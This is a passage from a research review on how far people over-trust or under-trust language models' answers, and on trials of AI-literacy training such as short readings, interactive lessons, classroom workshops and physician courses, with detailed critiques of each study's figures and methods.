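### The missing experiment

None of these studies randomly assigned some people to configure or correct a current language model and others only to watch, then asked both groups to predict how it would behave in new cases. Anthropic says it wants to study whether encouraging people to refine answers makes them more critical, which would partly address this gap.

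Researchers have used most parts of such an experiment separately. Karny and colleagues tested how well people predict a model's behavior. Everyone in their earlier study wrote a system prompt and everyone in their larger experiment was given one, so neither compared people who had written a prompt with people who hadn't. Rismani and colleagues varied what people knew about a writing assistant, but not whether they could configure it.

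Asking people to predict a system's behaviour is practical on a large scale. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, showed 1,250 people social media posts that one of 25 algorithms had ranked, then asked which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher. People predicted even complicated algorithms well, including some built on language models, if the algorithm followed a single familiar idea and applied it as they would. When any of these conditions wasn't met, they did little better than chance. An experiment on chatbots would therefore need some cases that common sense doesn't settle, since almost anyone can guess what a chatbot will do when instructed to be brief, whether or not they wrote the instruction.

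The experiment should also record how confident people are in each prediction. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. Seeing the model's explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. Configuring a model could also raise people's confidence much more than their accuracy, and researchers who measured only confidence would mistake that for learning.

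A fair test would pair each person who configures and corrects the model with someone who sees the same instructions, corrections and replies but can't change anything. Both would then predict the model's answers to the same new questions, including some that it gets wrong. Half the pairs could first get a short explanation of how the model works. If people learn by doing, those who made the changes should predict better than their partners. If they need some understanding of the model first, this advantage should appear mainly among pairs who got the explanation. If the sceptics are right, people who made the changes will be more confident than their partners but no more accurate.

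## How far people over-trust language models

People who design AI-literacy courses and chatbot interfaces mostly want to stop users relying on language models too much. How much they can achieve depends on how much people already over-trust models, and on whether some people trust them too little. The experiments that found the most over-trust used models that were wrong unusually often, sometimes because the researchers had arranged it. Other studies have found people who check every answer and people who reject good ones.

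### What models know and what people think they know

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared the confidence of GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini in their own answers with people's confidence in the same answers. Newer models have replaced all three, so the figures are out of date, but the method is still useful.

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 multiple-choice questions from school and professional exams and recorded the probabilities each model assigned to the letters A, B, C and D. If C had the highest probability, at 46%, the model's confidence in its answer was 46%. GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions in a few words. The researchers then showed it each of its answers, asked whether the answer was true or false, and used the probability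 of "true" as its confidence.

To measure human confidence, the researchers showed 122 people the questions with the models' answers and explanations, but without the probabilities. Each person judged 40 of the answers, estimating how likely each was to be right.

The researchers grouped the answers by confidence and compared each group's average confidence with the share that were correct:

calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group × |average confidence − share correct|)

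Suppose someone gives each of 30 answers a 90% chance of being correct, and 18 (60%) are correct. They give each of another ten a 50% chance, and five are correct. Their calibration error is 30/40 × 0.3 + 10/40 × 0 = 0.225.

Someone can be well calibrated without being able to tell correct answers from wrong ones, so the researchers also measured *discrimination*. This is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

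| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error: the model | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| Calibration error: people, ordinary explanations | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| Calibration error: people, matched wording | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| Discrimination: the model | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| Discrimination: people, ordinary explanations | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
| Discrimination: people, matched wording | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |

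People were much worse calibrated than the models on the exam questions, mainly because they were overconfident, but the calibration gap was small on the trivia questions. The *discrimination gap* was large for all three models. Their probabilities contained a good deal of information that people could not get from the explanations about which answers were wrong. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about an exam subject were no better at judging answers in that subject.

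The study probably exaggerates everyday over-trust. The researchers chose questions from across the models' full range of confidence, so people saw more doubtful answers than they normally would. GPT-4o mini got 63% of the chosen trivia questions right, but 85% of the full pool of 5,000.

### Longer explanations and more honest wording

Steyvers and colleagues also had the models write explanations that began by stating whether the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure of the answer. Some were long, some were short, and some gave no reasons. Another 179 people rated these versions.

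People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at telling which were right. Discrimination between right and wrong answers was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the statements without reasons, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, participants were sensibly less confident in an answer that began "I am not sure".

The researchers simulated wording that always matched the model's internal confidence by keeping only the ratings in which the two happened to match. For GPT-3.5, they kept the "not sure" versions when the model's confidence was 65% or lower and the "sure" versions when it was above 75%. Both gaps narrowed for all three models, as the table shows. The researchers chose the cut-offs that worked best on the same data, which makes the improvement look larger. But when they averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5,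 people's calibration error was still 0.203 and their discrimination 0.649, both better than with ordinary explanations.

Knowing which answers to doubt did not help people answer the exam questions. They agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. A warning that an answer is doubtful helps only people who already know the right answer or can look it up.

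### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026) ran three experiments at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School to test how often people follow wrong advice, which confidence ratings don't show. In their paper, *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, they use *cognitive surrender* to mean adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny, which they distinguish from deliberately handing over part of a task, as people do with a calculator.

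Participants answered seven questions that each had a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but the answer is 5. Some participants could consult ChatGPT, running GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to about half the questions and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, each with a short explanation.

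In the first experiment, with 359 people, those without the chatbot got 45.8% of the questions right. Those who had it got 71.0% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% right when it was wrong. They opened the chat for only about half the questions. When they did, they followed correct advice 93% of the time and wrong advice 80% of the time.

The 80% covers only the questions for which people opened the chat, and they may have opened it mostly when they were unsure. The chatbot's wrong answers were also ones that people tend to give unaided, so some participants would have given them anyway. The fall from 45.8% to 31.5% is therefore a better guide to the harm. Overall, people with the chatbot got about 51% right, slightly better than people without it, even though the chatbot was wrong half the time. But their confidence rose more than their accuracy, averaging 77% compared with 65% for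 people without the chatbot.

In another experiment, half of the 485 participants had 30 seconds per question. Shaw and Nave compared people who opened the chat at least twice with those who opened it once or never. Under time pressure, the frequent users got 71% right when the chatbot was right and 12% when it was wrong, while the others got 34% right overall. The chatbot could protect people from the effects of haste or make those effects much worse. However, participants chose how much to use it, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

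In the remaining experiment, the researchers paid some of the 450 participants 20 cents for each correct answer, entered them in a lottery and told them immediately whether each answer was right. These participants were more selective than the others, rejecting wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20%, and following correct advice slightly more often (92%, compared with 88%). But when the chatbot was wrong, they still got only 46% right, compared with 64% on a question they had to answer without it. The experiment can't separate the effects of payment and feedback, but Jones and colleagues' students, who were not paid for accuracy, also became much more selective once they learned the right answers.

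Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better system can be sensible. Their results show how often people adopted wrong answers, but are weaker evidence of how hard people had thought first. Someone who works through a problem, finds the chatbot's explanation convincing and switches to its wrong answer has made a mistake, but has not surrendered in the sense of giving up thinking.

### When people stop saying "I don't know"

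Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether access to a chatbot makes people less willing to leave a question unanswered, which Shaw and Nave did not study. In the five experiments reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, they asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer.

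The model was Step 3.5 Flash, made by StepFun. The researchers chose it because it was easy to build into the survey, and they wrote questions that it almost always got wrong. In the first experiment it answered live, and in the others participants saw recordings of its wrong answers.

In the second experiment, people without AI said they didn't know or left the answer blank 44% of the time, compared with 3% for people who could ask the AI. Across the experiments, when no money was at stake, people without AI were right 27.5% of the time and those with it 9.2%. One experiment measured confidence, which averaged 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it.

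People would have scored about this low by copying everything the AI wrote. One of the 18 recorded answers, that the turtle in the animated film *Momo* is green, is correct under the paper's marking. Another, that the football team wore white with blue trim, could earn a mark if someone shortened it to "white". Copying every answer would therefore have scored between 6% and 11%. In the three largest experiments, unpaid participants with AI averaged between 7% and 11%.

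In those experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. Payment made people with AI more accurate, but only to between 14% and 17%. In the first experiment to remind people of the payments at every question, they declined to answer 8% of the time with AI and 41% without it. People with AI lost about 6 cents per question on average, and people without it lost about half a cent. The results were similar when the advice appeared automatically, as it often does in search engines.

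Participants did not know that the AI was nearly always wrong. If chatbots had usually answered their questions about films correctly before, it was reasonable to trust this one, although Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people weren't sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, given how often it was wrong. The experiments show that people are susceptible to confident wrong answers, but not how often such answers mislead them in everyday life. The researchers say it is still untested whether people would be as likely to stop admitting ignorance if the AI were usually right. If they would, that would often be an improvement, since a right answer is generally more useful than "I don't know".

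### People who rely on models too little

In *Do Students Rely on AI?*, Zheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) studied 315 conversations that 182 students had with ChatGPT, running GPT-4, during an ordinary teaching session in autumn 2023. For half an hour, ChatGPT replaced the fellow students who normally helped with quizzes in science, mathematics, economics and public health. For each conversation, the researchers recorded whether ChatGPT was right, whether it addressed the student's question, whether the student followed its advice and whether the student's final answer was correct.

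Reliance was low overall, and students who had used ChatGPT badly on one question often did so again. Another 34 students assigned to use ChatGPT never used it. Low reliance isn't always under-reliance, because students are right to ignore a wrong answer. Most students had little experience with ChatGPT at the time, so students today may behave very differently.

*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) asked 199 people six factual questions, each with four possible answers. A chatbot running GPT-4.1 answered three correctly and three incorrectly, and gave links to sources. Participants could ask it more questions, search the web or use other AI tools. A browser extension recorded which pages they visited, so the study didn't rely on their memories of what they had checked.

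The researchers found both over-reliance and under-reliance. People who trusted chatbots more were more likely to accept the chatbot's answer, whether it was right or wrong. People who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot were less likely to accept its answer, even when it was right. This resembles Steyvers and colleagues' finding that people were poor at telling older models' right answers from wrong ones, although the two studies measured different things.

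### When people check

Most of the 199 people in Yazan and colleagues' experiment were consistent in whether they checked the chatbot's answers. For every question, 82 of them visited at least one website other than an AI tool, while 63 never did. Checking had no detectable link with whether the chatbot was right. Many participants said they checked when an answer sounded wrong, but the wrong answers evidently did not seem suspicious enough to make them check more often.

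Checking answers didn't always help, either. People who visited more websites were no more accurate, perhaps because the researchers had chosen questions on which websites disagree. People who consulted other AI tools more than average were more accurate, and Yazan and colleagues suggest doing so to verify answers. But people did no better on the questions where they consulted more AI tools than they usually did, so those who use several tools may just be better at this kind of task.

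Yazan and colleagues found evidence for the usual assumption that people check less when they trust more. People with more trust in chatbots were less likely to visit websites or consult another AI tool. They were more likely to ask the same chatbot further questions, which is a weak form of checking. However, the researchers measured trust after the task, so people who checked and found errors may have trusted chatbots less as a result.

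*Verification Without Distrust* (Pyae, 2026) found no such link between trust and checking in a survey of 153 people, most of whom used chatbots daily. About 67% said they double-checked information before acting on it, and the correlation between trust and checking was 0.01. The survey was large enough to make a strong link unlikely, but not to rule out a weak one. After Pyae excluded five people who gave the same response to every item, the correlation was −0.12, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.28 to 0.04.

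The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Pyae measured trust and checking with one survey question each, and people may say they double-check because they think they should. Yazan and colleagues tracked what people did, but the page had a search button, and the study included only people willing to install the extension. Many volunteers dropped out when they learned about the extension. Frequent users may also check certain things out of habit, however much they trust the chatbot. In Pyae's survey, 68% said they always verified facts, and 37% said they always verified creative ideas.

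Few people check facts in the chat itself, as Anthropic's analysis of conversations with Claude showed, but they may look things up elsewhere.

### What a warm tone does

Yazan and colleagues had half their participants use a warm chatbot. It gave the same answers as the neutral one but added emojis, emotional words and the opening "Amazing question!" The warm tone roughly doubled the odds that people would agree with a wrong answer. It had no detectable effect on how much they checked or on their overall accuracy.

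The effect on right answers narrowly missed statistical significance but was almost as large as the effect on wrong answers, which Yazan and colleagues emphasise. The warm tone probably made people more likely to agree with the chatbot whether it was right or wrong, which would help explain why their overall accuracy hardly changed when the chatbot was wrong half the time. Only seven people mentioned the tone when asked how they had decided what to believe, and four of them disliked it.

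This adds to the concern that people who customise a chatbot to be friendlier may make it less accurate. Even when a warm tone doesn't change the answers, it may make people more likely to accept wrong ones.

### What changes as models make fewer mistakes

In nearly all these experiments, the models were wrong between a third and all of the time. Current models are much more accurate on questions like these. Yazan and colleagues had planned to use questions that earlier models had failed, but newer models could answer most of them, so they had to write harder questions. Marcoccia and colleagues tested GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash on their film questions in July 2026, and the models often answered correctly.

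As models improve, over-trust can turn into under-trust without any change in users. If people think every answer has an 85% chance of being right, they are overconfident in a model that is right 60% of the time and underconfident in one that is right 95% of the time, but they are no better at picking out the second model's wrong answers. Steyvers and colleagues' results fit this pattern, since people were better calibrated on GPT-4o mini than on the less accurate models but about equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones. However, the comparison is weak evidence because the GPT-4o mini questions were also of a different kind.

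Rarer errors also make checking less rewarding:

time spent per error found = time per check / (error rate × chance that a check reveals the error)

If a check takes three minutes and catches every error, someone using a model that is wrong 20% of the time finds an error every 15 minutes of checking, on average. If the model is wrong 1% of the time and checks catch only half of its errors, finding one takes ten hours. Few people would spend that long checking answers for a film quiz, but it could still be worthwhile for drug doses. People who rarely find errors may stop checking both kinds of answer.

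The remaining errors may also be harder to notice. One of Step 3.5 Flash's answers wrongly put the actress Monica Bellucci in an Italian comedy, an error that anyone who had seen the film could have spotted. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong about the same character's car, but it named the right manufacturer and cited a database of cars in films. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, the chatbot's wrong answers tended to miss a condition in the question. For instance, it named French Guiana, which is a French territory and not a country, as the country with the most forest per person. The researchers had looked for questions like this, so their results don't show how common such errors are.

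Over-reliance, measured as the share of wrong answers that a user accepts, can rise even as the number accepted falls. Suppose a model gets 20 of 100 answers wrong and its user catches half of the errors. The next model gets only two of 100 wrong, but the user has stopped checking and accepts both. Over-reliance has risen from 50% to 100%, while the number of wrong answers accepted has fallen from ten to two. The total harm could still grow if the user now asks ten times as many questions, or more important ones.

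To find out how the balance is changing, researchers would need to vary how often a model is wrong. They could randomly assign people to models that are wrong 20%, 5% or 1% of the time, and have them use the models for several weeks on work with expert-checked answers. At each error rate, some mistakes should be obvious and others subtle, preferably ones that real models have made. The researchers should record how often people accept wrong answers, reject right ones, and check right and wrong answers, and how long the checking takes. Short experiments can't do this well. If a model is wrong 1% of the time, about two-thirds of people who see 40 answers, as Steyvers and colleagues' participants did, won't see any errors.

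## Does AI-literacy training make people rely on models more wisely?

Schools, employers and governments are trying to reduce over-reliance on language models partly by teaching people about AI. Trials show that even short courses can change how people use a chatbot, or how much they say they trust it. Few trials have tested whether people get better at telling a chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones after training, and the one that tested this most directly found no clear improvement.

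### What training covers and who has to provide it

AI-literacy courses vary in what they emphasise. The 4D framework, which Rick Dakan and Joseph Feller developed with Anthropic, covers delegation (deciding which work to give an AI), description (telling it clearly what is wanted), discernment (judging what it produces) and diligence (taking responsibility for what one does with the results). Only discernment directly concerns whether to believe an answer.

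Some educators think courses should also explain how models work. Haritz, Krone and Liebig (2026), in *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education*, argue that without this understanding a user has "no principled basis for deciding when to rely on" a system. In the example lesson they propose, pupils sort cards with animals on them, draw their sorting rules as a tree and then turn the rules into a program. At each stage they use a ready-made game, then alter it, then design their own. Haritz and colleagues argue from other people's research that such lessons would help people trust AI to the right degree, but they report no trial of their own.

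European law makes some training compulsory. Article 4 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, originally required companies that provide AI systems, and organisations that use them, to ensure that their staff were AI-literate. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council of the EU replaced the article through the *Digital Omnibus on AI*. These organisations must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among their staff and anyone else who operates AI on their behalf, but they do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a note from the law firm Lewis Silkin.

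According to the amending law, strict obligations did not suit every kind of organisation and particularly burdened small companies. The AI-literacy duty has applied since February 2025, but according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission publishes Q&A on AI literacy*, the European Commission said that national authorities would start enforcing it only on 3 August 2026.

Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains in its guidance, *AI literacy*, what the duty means in practice for organisations of every size that use AI systems, including chatbots. They need no certificate, standard course or AI officer, but the regulator advises them to keep records, because a lack of AI literacy could count as a breach of their duty of care, especially if it leads to harm. It suggests that training start with the basics and history of AI, its main technologies and its general risks, then cover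 the systems the organisation uses, and finally the needs of particular jobs. These suggestions are not binding and do not mention practice in checking answers.

Organisations have a lot of freedom under these rules and can comply without knowing whether their training works. The European Commission did warn, in an earlier version of its *AI literacy questions and answers*, that asking staff to read a system's instructions might be "ineffective and insufficient". The duty also does little for people who use chatbots at home. On 19 November 2026 the Council of the EU called for people at all stages of life to learn to use AI critically and responsibly, in conclusions announced as *Equipping Europeans for the age of AI*. The conclusions cover schools, universities and vocational training, according to The Brussels Times' *EU calls for AI literacy at every level of education and work* (2026).

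### Whether trained people accept fewer wrong answers

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested very short training on 36 final-year students at Estonian high schools. They randomly assigned 19 to read a full introduction to ChatGPT, which took 4.3 minutes on average. It included an explanation that ChatGPT works by predicting the next piece of text, screenshots of its mistakes, and advice on how to use it. The other 17 read only the opening, a general description of ChatGPT and its strengths, which took less than a minute.

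The students then worked through eight maths puzzles, each with a screenshot of GPT-4o's answer. Four of these answers were wrong. For each puzzle, students said whether they wanted to use GPT-4o's answer, and those who didn't chose from four other answers.

| | Read the full text | Read only the opening |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 48.7% | 55.9% |
| Right answers rejected | 36.8% | 19.1% |

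On average, students who had read the full text rejected about 0.7 more of the four right answers than the other students did, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.025). They also rejected about 0.3 more of the four wrong answers, but that difference could easily be chance. If those averages are accurate, the text made students more suspicious of ChatGPT without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

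However, the study was too small to establish that, and the paper's title is more definite than its results. The averages and spread that Puppart and Aru report give a 95% confidence interval for the effect on over-reliance that runs from a fall of 27 percentage points to a rise of 13, so the training could have been quite useful or somewhat harmful. The effect on under-reliance is also imprecise, with an interval from 2 to 33 points.

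The results fit reasonably well with the idea that the text gave students a general aversion to ChatGPT. Puppart and Aru doubt this explanation because such an aversion would also have made students accept fewer wrong answers. Students did accept fewer, by 7 percentage points, but the study can't show whether that was chance.

The way the researchers counted rejections may also have exaggerated the harm. When a student declined ChatGPT's answer, the researchers removed it from the options that followed, to stop students from declining automatically and then picking it anyway. A student who declined a correct answer to work out the puzzle first could therefore no longer choose it. If training encourages people to think for themselves before they look at the machine's answer, this design can make them appear to reject good advice. The researchers also excluded five students who read the training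 text in under 30 seconds, which may have left unusually careful readers in the trained group.

Taking longer to decide did not clearly help students tell right answers from wrong ones. Those who took longer over the wrong answers accepted fewer of them (correlation −0.41), but those who took longer over the right answers rejected more of them (0.35). The text did not seem to slow students down, since the two groups took about the same time to decide.

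Earlier trials had better results. Puppart and Aru cite one by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. In another, by Chiang and Yin, people relied less on wrong advice after reading a short warning that a system performed worse on unfamiliar data. Telling people when to be suspicious may be more useful than telling them that AI makes mistakes. Puppart and Aru point out that earlier experiments used simulated AI systems, which people may trust differently from ChatGPT.

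Longer training does not make people immune to a model's mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a study of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice without checking it enough, among 44 doctors in Pakistan. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

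The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from GPT-4o. Half of them, chosen at random, were offered the original suggestions, and the rest were offered suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. According to a summary in NEJM Clinician, about 70% of each group consulted the model. Independent doctors who did not know which group a participant was in scored the diagnoses and the reasoning behind them. Doctors offered the original suggestions averaged 84.9%, and those offered the flawed ones averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 20). The doctors' leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

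These averages include the three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the planted errors affected only the other three, the groups differed by about 28 points in those cases.

The trial shows that automation bias can persist after 20 hours of training. It doesn't show that the training did nothing, because all the doctors were trained, and untrained doctors might have done much worse. Some of the gap between the groups may not be automation bias, since a doctor who noticed and ignored every planted error would still have lacked the good advice that the other group received. To separate the effect of bad advice from that of missing good advice, Qazi and colleagues would have needed a third group that worked without ChatGPT.

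### What people gain from learning how a model works

In Rismani and colleagues' experiment, novices who had learned how a writing assistant worked wrote cover letters with more mistakes than people who had learned only how to use it. This is the most direct evidence against relying on explanations of how AI works.

Rismani and colleagues showed 24 people a nine-minute video explaining how a writing assistant worked, and showed another 24 a different, four-minute video. Both groups wrote letters with the assistant, and two of every five suggestions it made contained a deliberate mistake. The group that saw the longer video made more language errors per word in their finished letters, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation (d = 0.67, p < 0.05). They also accepted more faulty suggestions for the length of their letters. Faulty suggestions made up a larger share of those they accepted,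 but that difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.084).

Raters found the letters otherwise about equally good, with no significant differences in relevance, clarity or tone. The longer explanation also did not significantly change how often people asked for suggestions, edited them or wrote instructions. If it made people less careful, the effect was limited to small mistakes.

Too much trust in the assistant is only one possible explanation. Two-thirds of the people who saw the shorter video were native English speakers, compared with 42% of those who saw the longer one, and native speakers may find grammatical mistakes easier to spot. Rismani and colleagues found no significant sign that native language affected which suggestions people accepted, but a study of 48 people could easily miss such an effect. The longer video may also have tired people. Its viewers did worse on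 a simple true-or-false question about whether the assistant used AI, and the researchers think they misread the question.

The video may have misled viewers by explaining that the platform filtered the model's suggestions before showing them, which could have sounded like quality control. The filter removed duplicates and blocked content, and the researchers had added mistakes to some of the remaining suggestions. Neither this result nor the opposite one in the small pilot study shows what effect explaining where the assistant goes wrong would have had.

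Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, report a more encouraging result from LLMimic, an interactive lesson of about 15 minutes in which people play a language model in training. They first predict the next word in a text, as a model does when it learns from large amounts of writing. Next they learn to answer questions by imitating examples. Finally, they choose between two acceptable answers, trying to pick the one that would earn the higher reward. A score rises or falls after each choice, and short notes explain ideas such as why models invent facts.

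The researchers randomly assigned 274 American adults to take this lesson or watch a video about the history of AI. Each person then talked to one of three chatbots. One asked for a donation to Save the Children, another tried to get money without naming a cause, and the third helped people book a hotel while promoting certain hotels as "featured". People who had taken the lesson had 42% lower odds of giving money or choosing a promoted hotel.

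The 42% reduction is in the odds of giving in, so the proportional difference in how many people gave in is smaller. If half the untrained group had given in, for example, about 37% of the trained group would have. The result is barely statistically significant (p = 0.045), with a 95% confidence interval of 4% to 65% lower odds. Participants knew they would not lose real money, so they may have been more willing to pay than usual.

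The lesson reduced the chatbots' success in all three situations, including the request for a charitable donation. Fan, Ge and colleagues accept that the lesson may have made people more resistant in general, which would be a drawback when a chatbot is encouraging someone to exercise, for example. They also see signs of better judgement. Among people who agreed to pay, those who had taken the lesson gave more to charity than the others ($72 on average, against $63) and less to the chatbot that asked for money without a charitable cause ($43, against $61). These averages are weak evidence because they leave out everyone who refused.

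The trial also does not show that people resisted persuasion because they understood how models work. People who took the lesson rated their own AI literacy higher, at 55.2 out of 70 compared with 51.4, but differences in this rating or in trust did not explain who was persuaded. The lesson also gave examples of manipulation and showed how models use emotional appeals and personal details to persuade, so participants may simply have learned to recognise these techniques. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to compare the lesson with one about persuasion that left out how models learn.

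### What people gain from practice

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026), the trial that gave participants the most practice, studied 116 pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French middle school, 76 of whom had attended a two-hour workshop. The workshop explained how language models produce text and why they make mistakes, then had pupils use one in small groups. They received a goal and a prompt, predicted whether the prompt would get a satisfactory answer, tried it, judged the answer and revised the prompt if necessary.

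Two days later, all 116 pupils solved six science problems with a chatbot, usually GPT-4o mini. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, which pupils could use or replace with their own. Half of these prompts left out information the model needed, so they tended to produce vague or incomplete answers. Pupils did not know this.

| | Attended the workshop | Did not attend |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a poor prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
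| Accepted a good prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting a poor prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average score for final answers, out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The largest difference was that pupils from the workshop asked follow-up questions more than twice as often when a poor prompt was likely to have produced a poor answer. They also accepted fewer of the poor prompts. However, the results do not establish that they were better at telling poor prompts from good ones, because the workshop's effect on accepting poor prompts did not differ significantly from its effect on accepting good ones.

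The workshop may have taught pupils to write better prompts. When pupils who had not attended replaced a good prompt with their own, their final answers got worse, probably because their prompts left out something important. Pupils who had attended could replace a good prompt without a similar loss.

Clerc and colleagues also asked pupils whether each of the chatbot's answers was correct. The judgements of pupils from the workshop depended more on whether the prompt had been good or poor, which the researchers interpret as better judgement. This is reasonable because separate tests confirmed that poor prompts generally produced worse answers. But the researchers did not keep the conversations, to protect pupils' privacy, so they could not check whether pupils had correctly judged the answers they actually saw.

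The comparison itself also has limitations. Which classes attended the workshop depended on the school's timetable, so the classes may have differed in other ways, such as their ability in science. The analysis accounted for each pupil answering several questions, but not for whole classes attending or missing the workshop together, so the results are probably less certain than they look. The researchers also left out 27 pupils who attended the workshop but were absent for the test, and 19 others who did not finish all six problems. These pupils may have been weaker or less interested than the rest.

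The problems mostly tested whether pupils noticed that an answer was incomplete. A wrong answer that is confident and complete is harder to deal with, and asking the chatbot another question may not expose the mistake. The workshop did not teach pupils to check facts in other sources. Still, its modest effect on scores suggests that the new habits helped somewhat, at least when pupils were tested two days later with a chatbot still available.

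### Trusting a chatbot less with the right questions

Training can also help people decide whether to ask a chatbot at all. This could be especially useful in medicine, where people may recognise a risky question more easily than a wrong answer. A 2025 trial, *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, tested this with about 600 Australian adults who had no university education and had used ChatGPT in the past six months. Some watched a short animation about asking ChatGPT health questions, some saw the material as images, and others received neither.

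Participants then rated how likely they were to ask ChatGPT various health questions. For questions that would normally need a clinician's judgement, the average rating was 2.42 out of 5 after the animation and 2.69 after the images, compared with 3.12 in the control group. The groups did not detectably differ on less risky questions. These participants seem to have become more cautious only where caution was most appropriate, whereas the Estonian students also became warier of good answers.

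They also knew more about ChatGPT and trusted it less than the control group did. Lower trust may not be an improvement, because the trial did not test how accurate ChatGPT's answers were or whether participants could recognise a wrong one. It also measured what people intended to do rather than what they did. After watching a video about the risks, someone may say they won't ask ChatGPT about a worrying symptom, then ask it at night when no doctor is available. Even if they do avoid asking ChatGPT, whether that is good for them depends on what they do instead.

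### Why feeling informed is a poor test of training

Training may make people more confident without making them more careful. According to Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, people who considered themselves more AI-literate tended to overestimate their results by more when they used ChatGPT. Across two experiments, about 500 people answered logic questions from the American Law School Admission Test, half of them using AI. They then estimated how well they had done, and the researchers promised extra money for accurate estimates.

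People did better with ChatGPT but overestimated how well they had done. Normally, those who do worst on a test overestimate themselves the most, a pattern known as the Dunning–Kruger effect. This pattern reportedly disappeared when people used AI. Most users entered only one prompt per question, often copying in the whole question and accepting the reply, so they had little chance to notice where their own understanding or the model's answer was wrong.

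The researchers who found a link between AI literacy and overconfidence did not train anyone, so the link does not show that training makes people overconfident. Confident people may overrate both their knowledge of AI and their test results. Puppart and Aru cite studies that point in the other direction. In one, doctors who said they were not at all familiar with machine learning were seven times as likely as those who were extremely familiar with it to choose a treatment that matched an AI's recommendation. These studies are also correlational, and following a recommendation is not a mistake if the recommendation is good.

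The trials give reasons not to judge a course by asking participants what they learned. The Estonian students who read the full text felt better informed about how ChatGPT worked and how to use it, but were not clearly better at rejecting its mistakes. In the French school, pupils' ratings of their own attitudes to AI and thinking habits did not predict how they handled the chatbot or how well they scored. Employers who evaluate training with a satisfaction survey could easily choose a course that makes staff feel competent over one that makes them check the model's answers more.

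### Whether practice works better than explanation

The trials differ so much that it is difficult to say which part of the training matters:

| Trial | What people did | Time | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health questions trial | Watched an animation or saw images | Brief | No training | Less intention to ask risky questions |
| Puppart and Aru | Read about how ChatGPT works, fails and should be used | 4 minutes | A general introduction | Rejected more right answers; effect on wrong ones unclear |
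| Rismani and colleagues | Watched how a writing assistant works | 9 minutes | A video on how to use it | More errors in finished letters |
| Fan, Ge and colleagues | Played the part of a model in training | 15 minutes | A video on the history of AI | Less easily persuaded |
| Clerc and colleagues | Practised prompting and judging answers | 2 hours | No workshop | More follow-up questions, slightly better scores |
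| Qazi and colleagues | Took a course on using language models critically | 20 hours | No untrained group | Planted errors still lowered scores |

Training in which people did something generally had better results than training they only read or watched. This is only weak evidence that practice helps. The French workshop lasted almost 30 times as long as Estonian students spent on their text, and it tested participants on habits it had just taught them. The workshop also explained how models work, so its results don't show that the explanation was unnecessary. The Estonian study didn't test explanation alone, because its text gave practical advice as well as explaining how ChatGPT works.

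There is still good reason to expect practice to matter. Knowing that chatbots sometimes invent facts gives people a reason to doubt every answer, but no way to tell which ones are wrong. Practice can teach them to check answers, for example by asking for a source and opening it, or by working out their own answer before reading the chatbot's. It can also show them which doubts were justified, if they find out the correct answer afterwards. In the experiments by Shaw and Nave and by Jones and colleagues, people became much more selective about a chatbot's advice after they learned the right answers, although Shaw and Nave also paid people for being correct.

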